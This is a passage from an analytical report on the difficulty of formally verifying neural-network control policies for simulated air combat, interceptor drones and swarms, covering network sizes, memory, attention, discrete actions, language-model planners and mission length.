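Two of the most detailed descriptions of these policies come from IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) trained teams of simulated F-16 and A-4 jets to fight at close range with cannon. Each jet has four neural networks. One is for attacking, one for manoeuvring into position behind an opponent, and one for defending. The fourth, the commander, selects which of these three steers the jet. One co-author works at armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency.

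The steering networks were trained in one-against-one fights and the commander network in three-against-three fights. The same networks then won 83% of simulated battles between teams of ten. They can handle larger battles because each commander receives data only about its own jet, the two nearest opponents and the nearest friendly jet, so the number of inputs stays the same.

*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar design in two dimensions, with jets modelled on the French Rafale. Its tests went up to 15 against 15, although most of the largest battles ended in draws.

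*BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) presents a simulator for combat beyond visual range, in which aircraft fire guided missiles at distant opponents. Tan works at China's Air Force Engineering University. Sun and Tan trained teams in two-against-two combat. Their ten-against-ten runs only measured the simulator's speed, so they aren't evidence of a learned policy for that many aircraft.

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) reports flight tests in the Netherlands in which a small neural-controlled drone intercepted manoeuvring drones. One network directly sets the interceptor's throttle and control surfaces. The tests involved one interceptor and one target, so they don't show coordination.

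| Policy | Vehicles per side, training | Vehicles per side, largest test | Inputs | Network | Decisions per second | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor, van Hamersveld and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 114 | none found | 50 | 6 s in one example |
| 3D steering, Selmonaj and colleagues | 1 | 10 | none found | two layers of 200, attention module of 200, final layer of 200 | 100 | none found |
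| 3D commander, Selmonaj and colleagues | 3 | 10 | none found | same design | at least one per 15 steering steps | none found |
| 2D fighting, *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | 2 | 15 | 25 or 27 | layer of 100 with attention | 10 | 20 to 40 s |
| 2D commander, same paper | 3 | 15 | 34 | layer of 100 with recurrent memory | about 1, or more after certain events | 50 to 100 s |
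| Missile combat, Sun and Tan | 2 | none | 200 | none found | 2.5 | none found |

The input counts for the 2D networks are sums of the variables that the paper lists. Both IDSIA designs train a second network, called a critic, which scores decisions using information about the whole battle. The jets don't need the critic after training, so a proof would need to cover only the networks that act in flight.

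### What is not public

Armed forces and their contractors keep most policies in fielded systems secret, so the table covers research rather than fielded systems. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 and that the next stage would work towards combat between groups of aircraft. The announcement does not include the network's size or design. In *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics*, Li and Castor tested ways of predicting the winner of simulated two-against-two engagements fought by agents from the same programme, AI Reinforcements.

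A little more is known about DARPA's earlier programme, Air Combat Evolution. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes an agent from the programme's preliminary contest that switched between specialised policies, much as the IDSIA commanders do. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) reports that a team from the US Air Force and MIT later prepared a liquid time-constant network for live flight within six months. Each neuron in this type of network has a continuously changing state, which gives the network a form of memory.

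Search also explains that the test aircraft received data about its opponent from the opponent instead of from its own sensors. That data might be fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors could produce megabits per second. A proof about the test agent would therefore not cover much of what could go wrong in combat.

### Memory

A recurrent network carries memory from one control step to the next in internal values called the hidden state. In the two-dimensional battles, a commander with memory did better in evaluation than versions with attention or plain layers.

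A verification tool has to track the network's hidden state along with the vehicle's physical state. A jet whose network had 100 memory neurons would have 100 extra variables, compared with 12 in total for the quadrotor benchmark. Unrolling the network, which means making a copy of it for every time step, can avoid these extra variables, but the copies soon form a very large network.

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses hybrid zonotopes to avoid unrolling. A hybrid zonotope is a zonotope with extra multipliers that must each be either −1 or 1, so a set with nine of them can represent up to 2⁹ = 512 separate pieces. Such a set could describe a drone's possible positions to the left and right of an obstacle without including the obstacle.

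The problems in Zhang and Xu's March 2026 paper are still small. The main example is a pair of carts with four state variables. The controller has eight memory neurons, and a second recurrent network with four memory neurons replaces the carts' equations. Zhang and Xu computed exact reachable sets up to the fifth time step, with 0.1 s between steps. By then, nine neuron activations could be either on or off, up from three at the second step. If this number kept rising by two per step, it would reach 99 after 50 steps.

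The method can limit that growth by approximating the neurons that seem to matter least, but this makes the sets larger. The sets describe the network that models the carts, so a proof about real carts would also need a bound on how much the network differs from them, which the calculation doesn't include.

Hosseini and colleagues verified larger recurrent networks, with up to 64 neurons, but mostly over ten steps or fewer.

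A system can also have memory outside its network. The interceptor's network receives 38 values from the present, 38 from half a second ago and 38 from a second ago. If this window moves forward at every control step, software has to store the last 50 observations, or 1,900 numbers, and a proof has to account for all of them. The interceptor also uses a Kalman filter, which combines noisy measurements into a running estimate of the target's position. The estimate and its uncertainty would add more variables to the proof.

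### Attention and changing neighbours

An attention layer calculates a weight for each part of its input. In a swarm, it could let a drone give the most weight to the neighbour most likely to collide with it. The weights add up to 1, but they depend on the same uncertain states as the values they multiply, and simple bounds don't capture this dependence.

Suppose a drone has two neighbours, and the network combines the value 10 from one with the value 20 from the other. Each weight can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Because the weights must add up to 1, the result lies between 12 and 18. Interval arithmetic treats the weights as unrelated and gives

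0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 6 to 0.8 × 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 24

The computed range is three times as wide as the true one after a single operation, and the next control step would start from the wider range. A tool could avoid this error by tracking the sum, but none of the closed-loop proofs described earlier involves an attention layer.

Graph layers combine information from linked vehicles, such as those close together. The US Army Research Office supported *Action-Graph Policies* (2026), a paper on learning how agents' actions depend on each other. Tumlin and colleagues added graph networks to NNV3, but the tool's closed-loop analysis comes from earlier versions.

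Even a plain network becomes harder to verify if the aircraft's neighbours can change. When a different opponent becomes the nearest, the inputs that describe the nearest opponent jump, even though no aircraft has moved suddenly. In a ten-against-ten battle, an IDSIA commander could have any of 45 pairs of opponents and any of nine friendly jets as its neighbours, which makes 405 combinations. Zhou and colleagues have a theory for changing neighbours, but they measured how verification scales only on platoons.

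### Camera input

Networks that work directly with images have thousands of inputs, and a proof also needs a mathematical description of what the camera records from every possible position. In Akinwande and colleagues' emergency-braking test, more than a quarter of the cells stayed unresolved, even though the car had only two state variables.

Detection software draws a box around the target in the interceptor's camera image, and the Kalman filter turns a series of these boxes into estimates of position and speed. The steering network never receives the image, so a tool could analyse the network without the detector if the proof assumed a limit on the detector's errors.

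Such a limit may be hard to justify. In the simulator that van Hamersveld and colleagues used for training, the detector finds a target 150 m away only about 40% of the time, and the random errors in the box have no maximum size. A proof must cover the longest run of missed detections it allows, and the range of possible target positions keeps growing throughout that run. In the real flights, the detector had particular trouble when the interceptor approached from behind and the background wasn't clear.

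### Discrete actions

Many combat policies choose from a list of actions. In the two-dimensional battles, a jet with rockets chooses one of 13 heading changes and one of nine speeds, and decides whether to fire its cannon and whether to launch a rocket. This gives 13 × 9 × 2 × 2 = 468 possible combinations. Each aircraft in BVR Sim has 15 × 15 × 9 × 2 = 4,050 possible combinations. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) uses one agent that makes the same kind of choice, selecting a target for each weapon defending against a swarm.

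A small change in state can make such a network switch to a different action. If the computed set includes states that lead to different actions, a tool has to follow each future separately or merge them. With two possible actions at every decision, one aircraft in BVR Sim would have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible futures after 20 decisions, which take 8 s. Two aircraft would reach the same number in 4 s.

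Current tools can handle some discrete choices, such as the advisories in the VerticalCAS benchmark, but that benchmark has only ten steps. When two pilots were free to choose their accelerations, VenMAS timed out on the hardest cases after three steps.

Merging futures would work well for some actions. Neighbouring heading commands in BVR Sim differ by only about 6 degrees, so a single set could cover both without becoming much larger. The decision to fire a missile and a commander's choice between attack and defence are much harder to merge.

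### Language models as planners

Some researchers use language models to turn a written order into instructions for a swarm. In *SkySim* (2026), the model receives the order and each drone's current position, and outputs a list of target coordinates. Other software then flies the drones there. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) tests six language models on area coverage, formation flight and irrigation. These are general-purpose research projects, but the Pentagon's orchestrator challenge is for software with a similar role.

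The smallest model in that test, Qwen3 8B, has eight billion parameters, about 860,000 times as many as the quadrotor's controller and 58 times as many as the image classifier in the open-loop competition. Closed-loop tools have not verified networks anywhere near this size. It would also be hard to specify the set of all orders a commander might type.

However, a developer may not need to verify the language model. If the drones are safe for every list of coordinates that the software accepts, the model can output any list without causing a collision. The proof would then cover only the flight controllers and the software that rejects bad lists. SkySim instructs the model to keep drones at least 0.5 m above the ground, but the model may not comply, so the receiving software would have to enforce this limit.

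*PEACE* (2026) limits the model's output to a fixed set of actions that people can inspect. According to the paper, most existing planners either write free-form code or custom instructions that need checking again before every mission, or call the model at every step, which causes delays.

### The case that flight networks are small enough

Many networks that steer a vehicle directly have two or three layers of 64 to 256 neurons, for a total of 128 to 768. Tools have verified single vehicles with networks in this range, including the quadrotor with 192 neurons and the unicycle with 500. The two plain layers in the networks of Selmonaj and colleagues have 400 neurons, and the attention module and final layer add more. *Task-Oriented Formation Decision via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on herding an attacking swarm, uses lightweight fully connected networks and adapts them to groups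 of different sizes.

The interceptor's network may be small too. Its developers changed only two of the training algorithm's default settings, and the library they used gives this algorithm two layers of 64 neurons by default. If they kept that default, the network has about 11,800 parameters, not many more than the 9,300 in the quadrotor's network. However, it has 114 inputs, while the quadrotor's has 12.

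Extra inputs don't always improve a policy. In the two-dimensional battles, the best win rate among commanders that chose for one jet at a time was 64% with data on two opponents and 48% with data on three. Among commanders that chose for the whole team at once, the best rates were 61% and 60%. A developer who limited the number of neighbours to make verification easier might therefore lose no performance.

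Developers can also separate steering from tactics. BVR Sim uses conventional controllers to fly the aircraft, so the learned policy only chooses headings, altitudes, speeds and when to fire. But a proof would still depend on those controllers. A policy that Sun and Tan trained on the F-16 won 80% of its fights in an F-22 with a suitable controller, but none when the F-22 used the F-16's controller. A developer would probably need a separate proof for each type of aircraft.

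The features that make verification harder often seem to improve performance. Manganaris and colleagues warn that the complexity that made robots useful also limits confidence in their policies. Selmonaj and colleagues compared their jets with a team that had no commander, and that team lost 94% of ten-against-ten battles. It had also missed the staged training, so the lack of a commander may explain only part of the difference.

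### Policies that may not be safe to begin with

A tool can't prove a property that is false, and the air-combat policies may not avoid collisions reliably. Neither IDSIA paper lists a collision between two aircraft among the events that destroy a jet or reduce its reward. Jets are penalised for crashing into the ground or leaving the map, but training doesn't directly teach them to avoid each other.

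Friendly fire is a similar problem. In the two-dimensional battles, trained jets sometimes hit teammates even though they lose points for it. The developers tried also penalizing the jet that was hit, which made these accidents slightly rarer but led to more draws. They kept the original reward because it gave better combat results. A perfect tool would therefore return "falsified" for the property "no jet ever hits a teammate".

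### A 20-minute mission

The time a proof has to cover may be a bigger obstacle than the size of the network. Suppose a drone flies for 20 minutes and its network acts ten times a second:

20 × 60 × 10 = 12,000 control steps

The 20-minute mission has 12,000 steps, 240 times as many as the quadrotor benchmark's 50. It would have 60,000 steps at the interceptor's rate of 50 decisions a second. The longest episodes in the two-dimensional battles had 1,000 steps.

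Computing time alone wouldn't rule out such a proof. CORA verified the quadrotor in 33 s, or 0.66 s per step, so 12,000 steps would take 2.2 hours at the same rate. Precision is the greater difficulty. If the computed set widened by 1% per step, it would be 1.6 times its original width after 50 steps and more than 10⁵¹ times after 12,000.

Some missions need much shorter proofs. The interceptor's network takes over only for the final approach, which lasted about 6 s, or 300 steps, in the simulated example. A developer can also divide a repetitive mission into identical parts. If a tool proves that a hovering drone always returns to its initial set of states after five seconds and stays safe in between, applying that proof 240 times covers the full 20 minutes.

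The method works only if every state variable returns to its starting range. The quadrotor benchmark requires only the altitude to settle, so its existing proof isn't enough. It is also much harder to apply the method in combat, where an opponent can push the drones into a new arrangement every few seconds.
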